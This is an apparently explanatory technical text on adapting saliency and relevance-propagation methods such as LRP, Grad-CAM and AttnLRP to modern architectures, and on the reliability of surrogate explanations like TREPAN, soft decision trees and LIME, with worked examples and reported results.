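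Gibaru and Nyiri used each rule throughout the network and did not try a composite, so the tests from 2020 remain the most direct evidence on that point. Other methods restore the contrast by subtraction. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) still subtracts an all-class map to isolate what belongs to a single class. In the worked example, the two maps differ by 0.0024 per entry after five layers, and subtracting and rescaling them stretches that difference to full contrast. The resulting picture looks strongly class-specific even though the class controlled about a quarter of one percent of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues concluded that contrastive LRP does not change the convergence itself.

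Users of LRP can check a new network for this loss directly by computing maps for two classes on an image that contains both objects, before any subtraction or rescaling. This check does not work for a network that predicts a quantity such as temperature, because there is no second class to compare. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises users of LRP on such networks to justify the rule they choose for each layer. They can do this by measuring cosine similarity convergence, which requires only random vectors at an upper layer and no classes.

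## Adapting a saliency method to a new architecture

Newer architectures contain layers that the original rules of LRP and DeepLIFT do not cover. Carrying a rule-based method to a new network takes four steps:

1. List every operation between input and output. The printed list of layers is not enough, because the addition in a ResNet skip connection or the product in an attention layer often appears only in the code.
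2. Mark the operations that have no valid rule. A valid rule satisfies conservation: the relevance it passes down adds up to the relevance it received, counting any share that goes to a bias. It should also give nothing to an input whose value is zero, because the rule for the layer below may divide by that value.
3. Rewrite the network into an equivalent one without the troublesome operation, which is called canonization, or derive a new rule.
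4. Check that the rewritten network gives the same outputs as the original, that relevance adds up from layer to layer, and that hiding the highest-scoring features changes the output more than hiding random ones.

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann et al., 2021) describes Zennit, a PyTorch library that automates much of step 3. The user supplies a composite, which assigns a rule to each layer, and canonizers, which temporarily rewrite the network while Zennit computes the explanation. Zennit works on PyTorch modules, so a ResNet block needs a canonizer that splits it into parts with their own rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which instead follows the graph of elementary operations that automatic differentiation records.

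### Folding batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is the layer that most often needs rewriting. During training it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. Afterwards it uses fixed averages $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=s\,(x-\mu)+b_{BN},\qquad s=\frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

A dense or convolutional layer also multiplies and adds, so the two can merge into one layer that computes the same function. If the normalisation follows a layer with weights $w_{jk}$ and biases $b_k$, the merged layer has

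$$w'_{jk}=s_kw_{jk},\qquad b'_k=s_k(b_k-\mu_k)+b_{BN,k}.$$

If the normalisation comes first, the merged layer has

$$w'_{jk}=w_{jk}s_j,\qquad b'_k=b_k+\sum_jw_{jk}\,(b_{BN,j}-s_j\mu_j).$$

For example, a layer with inputs $(1,1)$ and weights $(3,-1)$ has a weighted sum of 2, which the normalisation $y=-(x-4)$ maps to an output of 2. Folding the normalisation into the layer gives weights $(-3,1)$ and a bias of 4, so the output is still $-3+1+4=2$. We now apply the $z^+$ rule, ignoring the bias and passing relevance unchanged through the normalisation.

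| Network | Positive contributions | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 3 from the first input | (2, 0) |
| Folded | 1 from the second input | (0, 2) |

The two networks compute the same function, but the rule gives them opposite explanations. The folded network's explanation is closer to the truth, because raising the first input lowers the output. However, it assigns 2 to the second input, which contributes only 1, because the rule ignores the bias.

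The error in the unfolded network comes from passing relevance unchanged through a layer that reverses the sign. LRP-0 gives $(-3,1)$ on both networks if it treats the normalisation as a linear layer with a bias. When $s$ is positive, folding doesn't change the $z^+$ shares in this set-up. It still changes the $\epsilon$-rule's shares, because the shift by $\mu$ changes the total that the rule divides by.

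Some early LRP work skipped normalisation layers in this way. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared skipping with folding on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Judging the heatmaps by eye, they preferred folding for convolutional networks. For dense networks with batch normalisation, neither method gave usable heatmaps, even though folding rewrites the network exactly. The networks classified 97 to 98% of the digits correctly, but the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image.

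Padding complicates merging a normalisation layer into the convolution that follows it. The padding zeros are added after the image is normalised, so the normalisation's shift does not apply to them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a normalisation that adds 1 and a 2×2 filter of ones. The merged bias is 4 in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners. A standard convolution has only one bias value per filter, so the rewritten network must add these values as a separate map.

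DenseNet needs a further step. Each of its blocks gathers the outputs of several earlier blocks, normalises them, applies a ReLU and then a convolution. The earlier convolutions feed many blocks with different normalisations, so the normalisation cannot merge backwards, and the ReLU separates it from the convolution ahead. Pahde and colleagues swap the two operations by changing the activation function:

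$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(x))=\mathrm{BN}(T(x)),\qquad T(x)=\begin{cases}x&\text{if }\mathrm{BN}(x)>0\\ z&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad z=\mu-\frac{b_{BN}}{s}.$$

The threshold $z$ is the value that the normalisation maps to zero. After the swap, the normalisation comes directly before the convolution and can be folded into it. For positive $s$ the condition means $x>z$, and for negative $s$ it means $x<z$. The paper mistakenly gives $x<-z$ for negative $s$. With the normalisation $-(x-4)$, the threshold is 4 and an input of 2 should give 2, but the printed condition gives 0. Comparing the outputs of the two networks, as in step 4, would reveal the error.

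Sometimes folding should change only part of a layer. The Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures, passes 180 numbers to a dense layer, and only 48 of them come from the normalised image features. Folding must not change the weights for the other inputs, which represent the question and the coordinates.

### Measured effects of folding

Pahde and colleagues tested whether folding improves explanations on 50 ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images per class. The table shows their results before and after folding, using LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ in the convolutional layers and the $\epsilon$-rule in the dense ones. Faithfulness is the average drop in the class score as the most relevant regions are blurred. Localisation is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. Sensitivity is the change in the map after small changes to the image, and class similarity comes from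 the random-logit test.

| Network | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
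| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

DenseNet gained the most. Without folding, its maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the output. Sensitivity did not improve for the other three networks, and their maps became slightly less stable under this rule.

The choice of rule can reverse the result. With LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$ in the convolutional layers, folding EfficientNet-B0 lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 and localisation from 0.79 to 0.73. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, folding lowered faithfulness for both this network (0.18 to 0.11) and the larger EfficientNet-B4 (0.12 to 0.08). Pahde and colleagues conclude that the rule is poorly suited to EfficientNets, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because folding also lowered localisation for Excitation Backprop on EfficientNet-B0, from 0.79 to 0.72. On Pascal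 VOC, where objects are less often in the centre, localisation for Excitation Backprop rose from 0.26 to 0.37.

Class similarity increased for DenseNet under all three rules. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps concentrating more on the object and therefore resembling each other. The convergence of non-negative matrix products would also raise the score, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish a better-focused map from one that no longer carries information about the class.

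In a search over 2,592 configurations of the $\gamma$-rule on VGG-13, folding also had a large effect on which value of $\gamma$ in the lowest layers gave the most faithful maps. Someone who tuned the rule on the original network should therefore tune it again after folding.

### Grad-CAM outside convolutional networks

Grad-CAM depends on assumptions about its feature maps. It treats each position in a map as standing for the part of the image beneath it. It also gives each channel a single weight, the average gradient, as if the channel mattered equally everywhere. This is exactly right for a network that ends in average pooling and one dense layer, as ResNet-50 does. Its class score is

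$$f=b+\sum_kw_k\,\frac1Z\sum_pA^k_p,$$

so the gradient equals $w_k/Z$ at every position and averaging loses nothing. Before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the values in the map add up to $f-b$.

VGG-16 has three dense layers after its last feature map, and these weight each position separately. Suppose a channel raises the class score in the left half of the image, with a gradient of +1, and lowers it in the right half, with a gradient of −1. A saliency method that averages the gradients over all positions gives this channel a weight of zero, so the channel disappears from the saliency map however strongly it affected the prediction.

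The resolution of a Grad-CAM map depends on the layer used. For a 224×224 image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 gives a 14×14 grid and that of ResNet-50 a 7×7 grid. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its channels respond to edges and textures that may raise the class score in one place and lower it in another. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which summarises these varying effects poorly. Maps from two layers can therefore differ both in resolution and in how well the method's assumptions hold.

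The layers of a vision transformer don't produce the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B-16, for example, turns a 224×224 image into 196 patch tokens. Attention layers then mix information between tokens. A user can arrange the patch tokens in a 14×14 grid and apply Grad-CAM's formula, but after several layers a token may carry information from anywhere in the image. Models like ViT-B-16 compute the prediction from one additional token, the class token. At the output of the last layer, the patch tokens no longer influence the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The user therefore has to take the tokens from an earlier point in the model.

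In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) adapted Grad-CAM differently, weighting the last layer's attention map by its gradient. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested this version on ViT-B-16 with 3,200 ImageNet images. They scored it by the area between two removal curves, as Gibaru and Nyiri did for LRP, but removed pixels instead of blurring patches. It scored 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a random map, 0.80 for gradient times input and 6.19 for their own method, AttnLRP. The last attention map shows which tokens that layer drew on, but not what the earlier layers did.

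The same adaptation did much better at question answering. With the language model Mixtral 8x7b, it ranked a word of the correct answer first in 82% of cases. These tests do not cover Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens, which might score differently.

### Why transformers break conservation

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The match between the query of token $j$ and the key of token $i$ gives a score $q_{ij}$. A softmax turns the scores for each $j$ into positive weights $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

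$$y_j=\sum_ip_{ij}v_i,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{q_{i'j}}}.$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current input, so it is not a fixed linear function and folding cannot remove it.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) examines how gradient times input behaves when applied to these transformer operations. Its attributions add up to the rate at which the output grows when all inputs grow in proportion. This rate equals the output for a linear layer without a bias, but not for these operations.

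| Operation | Output | Sum of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $wx$ | $wx$ | $wx$ |
| Product, $ab$ | $ab$ | $2ab$ |
| Softmax of $N$ equal scores | $1/N$ each | 0 |
| Layer normalisation | $y$ | Almost 0 |

The attributions for the product add up to twice its output. DeepLIFT has the same fault on LSTM gates. A softmax over $N$ scores returns $1/N$ for each even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged but alters the attributions. When there are two scores and both are 1, the attributions of the first output are 0.25 and −0.25. When both are 5, they are 1.25 and −1.25.

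Layer normalisation does the most damage. Doubling all its inputs leaves the output practically the same, so the attributions cancel. Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\Bigl(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Bigr)\sum_iR(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, one millionth of the total remains. The individual scores may still be large, with positive and negative ones cancelling, so the heatmap looks normal.

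If the scores $q_{ij}$ and the tokens both average to zero, the total attribution for a whole attention head is off by twice the covariance between them, multiplied by the gradient. This covariance is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the tokens. In a transformer that classified MNIST digits, the sums of the attributions were almost anticorrelated with the output they were supposed to add up to.

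### Relevance rules for attention

Three sets of rules repair these operations in different ways.

| Method | Softmax | Product of weights and values | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Passes relevance unchanged | LRP-0 for both factors, then rescaling to restore the total | Passes relevance unchanged |
| Ali and colleagues | Receives no relevance | LRP-0, for the values only | Treats the divisor as a constant |
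| AttnLRP | Linear approximation with a bias | Half to the weights, half to the values | Passes relevance unchanged |

Chefer and colleagues use their rules to find the relevance of every attention weight. In each layer they multiply this relevance by the gradient, keep the positive part and average over the attention heads. They then add an identity matrix for the skip connection and multiply the matrices of all layers together. Unlike a raw attention map, the result depends on the class. However, it contains only evidence in favour of the class and does not cover neurons outside the attention layers.

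Their softmax rule can also make relevance explode. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and each weight receives a relevance of 0.5. The rule passes this relevance unchanged to the scores, so the score of 0 receives 0.5, and the next rule divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues tried the softmax rule on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, with their own rules in all other layers. Relevance reached a magnitude of about $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP, and the heatmap looked like random noise.

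Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights $p_{ij}$ and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. The layer is then linear in the tokens, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_ip_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}p_{i'j}}R(y_j).$$

A programmer only has to call PyTorch's `detach()` on these two quantities, which stops gradients from flowing through them, and then compute gradient times input. The resulting attributions nearly satisfy conservation, with small errors that probably come from biases.

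The two rules were tested on nine datasets by starting from an empty input and adding the most relevant words or nodes first. The score is the average probability of the correct class as they are added. On the SST-2 film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847, the attention rule alone 0.855, the normalisation rule alone 0.907 and both rules together 0.908. On the IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input (0.911 against 0.920). Most of the improvement therefore came from the layer normalisation rule.

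The attention rule assigns zero relevance to the attention weights, queries and keys, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes, so the explanation covers what the model took from each token but not why it attended to that token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the early code applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions of the dense blocks, which matters to anyone rerunning that code.

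AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax as well. If the softmax outputs $s_i$ receive relevance $R_i$, the scores $x_i$ receive

$$R'_i=x_i\Bigl(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Bigr).$$

In the example above, the scores 2 and 0 receive relevance of −0.76 and 0. The next division is safe because the zero score receives no relevance. The scores' relevance no longer adds up to the 1 that arrived, because an implicit bias absorbs the remaining 1.76. Achtibat and colleagues count this share as preserved. The formula also still depends on the size of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes the relevance without changing the output.

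For the product of weights and values, AttnLRP applies the $\epsilon$-rule and then halves the result, which removes the double counting:

$$R(p_{ij})=\sum_d\frac{p_{ij}v_{id}}{2y_{jd}+\epsilon}R(y_{jd}),$$

where $d$ runs over the components of the vectors.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several models. The first three columns below show the area between removal curves, as in the Grad-CAM test, and the last shows how often the top-ranked word belonged to the correct answer. The rollout in the second row is a later version of Chefer's method without the LRP rules.

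| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Ali and colleagues, with the $\gamma$-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

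On the vision transformer, nearly all the improvement over Ali's rules came from using the $\gamma$-rule in the linear layers to reduce noise. The new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax on such models when speed matters, and they warn that $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model.

The attention rules made more difference in language models, above all in Mixtral. In this mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several dense networks, called experts, and a router that uses a softmax to choose and weight a few of them for each token. Ali's paper does not cover such layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended its approach by treating the router's weights as constants. They then replaced one group of rules at a time, and accuracy rose from this baseline's 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, to 0.78 with a rule for the products inside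 the dense networks, and to 0.96 with a rule for the router. This test relies on the assumption that the model bases its answer on the answer's own words in the text, which is plausible but not certain. Results improved in the same order in the removal tests on LLaMa, which do not depend on this assumption.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same kind of rules for models that process both text and images. It treats the softmax and the attention product separately and uses an identity rule for normalisation.

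### Relevance for word position

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier rules give this information no relevance of its own. In the simplest design, the model adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$, and the $\epsilon$-rule can divide the relevance of the sum:

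$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(E_i+P_i)}{E_i+P_i+\epsilon}.$$

If one component is 0.6 in the embedding and 0.4 in the position vector, the position vector receives 40% of that component's relevance. Whether earlier methods violated conservation depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues used the sum $E_i+P_i$ as the input, which loses no relevance. Relevance is lost only if someone counts the embedding's share and discards the position vector's.

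Recent language models such as LLaMA use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Bakish and colleagues assign relevance to these rotations in each layer and add it to each token's score. Their method requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it can build on AttnLRP but not on Ali's attention rule.

The gains over AttnLRP were mostly modest. On LLaMa 3-8B, the score for adding the most relevant tokens first rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. On Tiny-LLaMa, the error in one test fell by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. The paper reports a 51% reduction for the method, but that figure is for a variant that uses position relevance alone. In the other error test on the same model, the full method had a slightly higher error than AttnLRP (4.08 against 4.03).

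Results on DeiT, a family of vision transformers, were also mixed. Accuracy held up better with the new method, by about 4 points on average, when the least relevant pixels were removed first. But the new method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons where the most relevant pixels were removed first.

The final scores include only the positive contributions from each layer. Bakish and colleagues prove that the propagation rules conserve relevance, but once the negative contributions are dropped, the scores in the map need not add up to the model's output. A check of conservation therefore has to use the relevance values from before this step.

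## Fitting a surrogate model to a deep network

LIME, Kernel SHAP and extracted trees need only a network's outputs, so they run on a ResNet or a transformer without canonization or new rules. Their explanations can still be unjustified, because the user compares the surrogate with the network on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like the training data. A simple surrogate may also fit a deep network badly, and random sampling makes the result vary between runs.

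### Decision trees that imitate a whole network

The key measure for a global surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy compares the surrogate's answers with the true labels.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduces TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it works downwards, because each split divides the training examples among more branches. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and labels them with the network's predictions. At each step, it expands the branch that could most improve the tree's fidelity to the network, so the user can stop at any size. A split can test a single feature or an "m-of-n" condition, such as "at least 3 of these 5 symptoms".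 Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) presents the method as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. Craven and Shavlik report high fidelity and good scaling to large networks, but the networks of 1995 were far smaller than VGG-16.

A constructed example shows how fast a tree can grow as a network deepens. Let the network output 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two inputs, one hidden layer with two ReLUs is enough:

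$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

Arranging such pairs like the rounds of a knockout tournament doubles the number of inputs with each added layer. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so a tree that tests one input at a time has to test all of them on every path.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | ReLUs in the network | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
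| 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 65,536 |

A tree that is stopped early is not useful even as an approximation, because a branch that leaves even one input untested is right for exactly half of the cases that reach it. With m-of-n splits, however, 17 leaves are enough for 16 inputs, because the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1. Tree size therefore depends on the type of split as well as on the network's depth. A network trained on photographs may behave differently, but a user who has only its outputs cannot be sure of that in advance.

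DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced in 2016, uses the network's internal activations and works backwards one layer at a time. It first fits a tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if unit 5 exceeds 0.3 and unit 9 is below 0.1, the class is cat". It then fits trees that predict each of these conditions from the layer below, and continues down to the input. Finally, it substitutes the lower rules into the higher ones to get rules about the input, and deletes contradictions and repetitions from them.

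The substitution can multiply the rules very quickly. Suppose two rules with three conditions each describe the class, and two three-condition rules from the layer below describe each of those conditions. Each original rule becomes $2^3=8$ rules, for a total of 16 with up to nine conditions each. Substituting one layer further down turns each of these into $2^9=512$ rules, for a total of 8,192 with up to 27 conditions each. Deletion may shrink this number considerably. However, the trees are approximations, and errors in the lower ones carry over into every rule that uses them.

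*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a more favourable result for methods that use a network's internal representations. Its algorithm extracts a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than any known algorithm that learns trees from data or queries alone. The guarantee assumes that the network already linearly represents whether an input follows each path from the root of the tree, which a user would have to establish separately.

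Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree instead. At inner node $i$ of their soft tree, an input $x$ takes the right-hand branch with probability

$$p_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x\cdot w_i+b_i)}},$$

where $w_i$ is a learned filter covering the whole input and $\beta$ controls how abrupt the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. Gradient descent trains all the nodes together, using targets that combine the network's predictions with the true labels. The table gives test accuracy for trees of depth 8 or 9. Letter contains numerical descriptions of capital letters, and Connect4 contains positions from the board game.

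| Dataset | Network | Tree trained with the network's help | Tree trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Letter | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Connect4 | – | 80.60% | 78.63% |

Accuracy sets limits on fidelity but does not measure it. On MNIST, the distilled tree and the network must disagree on at least 2.45% of the digits (the gap between their accuracies) and at most 4.03% (the sum of their error rates). Fidelity is therefore between 96.0% and 97.5%, compared with 93.7% to 95.2% for the tree trained on labels alone, so distillation brought the tree closer to the network. On Letter, the distilled tree's fidelity is at most 85.1%, so for at least one letter in seven it would explain an answer that the networks did not give.

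Accuracy is the right measure here because Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. They did not vary the depth of the network, so the larger gap on Letter is not evidence about depth. The trees are not especially small. A path in the MNIST tree passes through eight filters with 784 weights each, although a reader can view each filter as an image.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) point out in *S-LIME* that trees fitted to sampled queries can also vary between runs. If a new sample changes the first split, every split below it may change too.

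### LIME on an image, step by step

A local surrogate only has to match the network near one input. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, list the default settings for each step on images:

1. The quickshift algorithm makes the superpixels, about 60 on average for their ImageNet photographs.
2. In each of 1,000 copies, every superpixel has a 50% chance of staying visible, and otherwise its mean colour replaces it.
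3. A copy's weight depends only on how many superpixels are still visible.
4. The linear fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The way the first step cuts up the image affects the scores. With a very wide kernel, so that all copies count equally, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ approaches

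$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr),$$

where $z_j=1$ means that the superpixel is visible. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when it detects a complete shape, and hidden superpixels turn black. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels, all of it is visible in a fraction $2^{-p}$ of the copies, or $2^{-(p-1)}$ of those in which one given part is visible. Each part therefore receives $2^{-(p-1)}$. A shape inside one superpixel scores 1, but if the segmentation cuts it into four, each part scores ⅛ and the total is only ½. The score halves even when just a few pixels of the shape fall into a second superpixel.

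The replacement colour matters as well. For a linear model with weight $\lambda_u$ at pixel $u$, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\xi_u$ the original value and $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement. A patch of uniform colour equals its own mean, so under the default setting it scores 0 however much the model relies on it. A black fill would reveal its contribution, but would in turn miss the contribution of black objects.

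Hiding half of the superpixels makes the copies very different from the photographs the network was trained on. With 60 superpixels, only about one copy in 15,000 keeps at least three quarters of them, so a standard run of 1,000 copies will probably contain none. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found that on ImageNet, the distance between LIME's copies and the original image was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, which is about what blacking out half of an image would produce.

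*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measures how unreliable the network's outputs become as more of each image is masked. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the images where it gives its prediction a probability of 80%. The table shows the largest calibration error over all degrees of masking, where 0 is perfect.

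| Network | Hidden parts set to zero | Hidden parts blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.071 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP (an image-text model) | 0.201 | 0.055 |

Blurring greatly reduced the error for three of the networks but made almost no difference for ResNet-50, so a fill that works on one architecture may not suit another. The usual correction divides all logits by one constant, called a temperature, chosen on ordinary images. This correction raised the vision transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306 when hidden parts were set to zero.

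Decker and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each range of masking, which reduced the error to 0.008. On the same network, LIME's average sensitivity to tiny changes in the input fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Their theorem adds little to this evidence because, at 95% confidence, its bound on the mean squared error of an explanation is above 4.8, while two sets of Shapley values for a probability cannot differ by more than 4 on that measure. The correction preserves the order of the classes for each copy, but the surrogate is then fitted to adjusted probabilities that the deployed network does not produce.

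In the third step, two papers give the same kernel width very different meanings. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default as a kernel based on cosine distance with a width of 0.25, which gives a copy with half its superpixels visible a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2}{2\times0.25^2}\right)\approx0.50.$$

Tan and colleagues also call 0.25 the default, but their formula uses the squared Euclidean distance between the masks, which equals the number of hidden superpixels. For an image with 20 superpixels, a copy with half of them hidden then has a weight of $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. Practically only the unaltered image affects the fit, and the ridge penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. The cosine kernel instead gives typical copies similar weights, so the result is close to an unweighted regression. Papers that report using "LIME with kernel width 0.25" therefore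 also need to state which distance they used.

### What the linear fit misses

For a table of numbers, LIME divides each column into four ranges containing equal shares of the data. The surrogate records only whether a sample falls into the same range as the input being explained in each column. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated the coefficients that this version approaches when the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that feature, so unused features receive zero, but the factor of proportionality differs between features. For $f=10x_1-10x_2$ and a kernel width of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient became zero.

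The coefficient disappears because the method divides each feature's values into ranges. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whose value is 0.43. Its range runs from 0 to 0.674, with a midpoint of 0.337. After weighting with a width of 0.53, the samples centre on $0.43/(1+0.53^2)\approx0.336$, almost exactly the midpoint. The feature's average inside the range then nearly equals its average outside. The coefficient depends on the difference between these two averages, so it is close to zero even though the model uses the feature.

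This calculation measures distance between the samples themselves, but the default software uses the recorded ranges, so the critical width will not apply to it exactly. A second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), analyses the default version. That version also behaves well for linear models, but it can give misleading explanations of models that divide the input space into regions with constant outputs, as decision trees do. Taking more samples removes neither problem, nor does it make the surrogate exact. Even for a linear model, the surrogate's prediction at the input being explained generally differs from the model's.

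Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on deep networks, using 1,000 images for each network. They summed the Integrated Gradients attributions within each superpixel. The two methods should agree if a network responds almost linearly as superpixels disappear. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels in both methods' top fives divided by the number in either.

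| Network | Layers | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 88 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 121 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 159 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the two methods share between two and three of their top five superpixels, well above the 0.05 expected by chance. The overlap may decline because deeper networks are harder to approximate with a linear model, but accuracy also rises with depth and the ImageNet networks process larger images, so these differences could also contribute. Random sampling lowers the overlap too, and separating that effect would require comparing LIME with its own reruns.

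### Sampling error

A short calculation gives the size of the random error. Assume that each superpixel is visible in half of the copies, independently of the others, and that all copies have equal weight. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap between the network's outputs and the best linear fit. A variable that equals 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of ¼, so each coefficient has a standard error of about

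$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n/4}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $s=0.15$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error is about 0.0095. Suppose the true effects of two superpixels are 0.030 and 0.025. The estimated difference between these effects has a standard error of $\sqrt2\times0.0095\approx0.0134$, nearly three times the true difference of 0.005, so LIME ranks the superpixels in the wrong order in about 35% of runs.

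| Copies | Standard error of a coefficient | Wrong order | Two runs give the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 35% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 0.0042 | 20% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 12% | 79% |
| 19,500 | 0.0021 | 5% | 91% |

Two runs with 1,000 copies therefore agree on the order barely more than half the time. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *BayLIME* that 100 copies took about 20 seconds with Inception V3 on their equipment, and that the time grew in proportion to the number of copies. At that rate, 19,500 copies would take about 65 minutes. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference between two superpixels, so halving the difference quadruples both the number of copies and the time.

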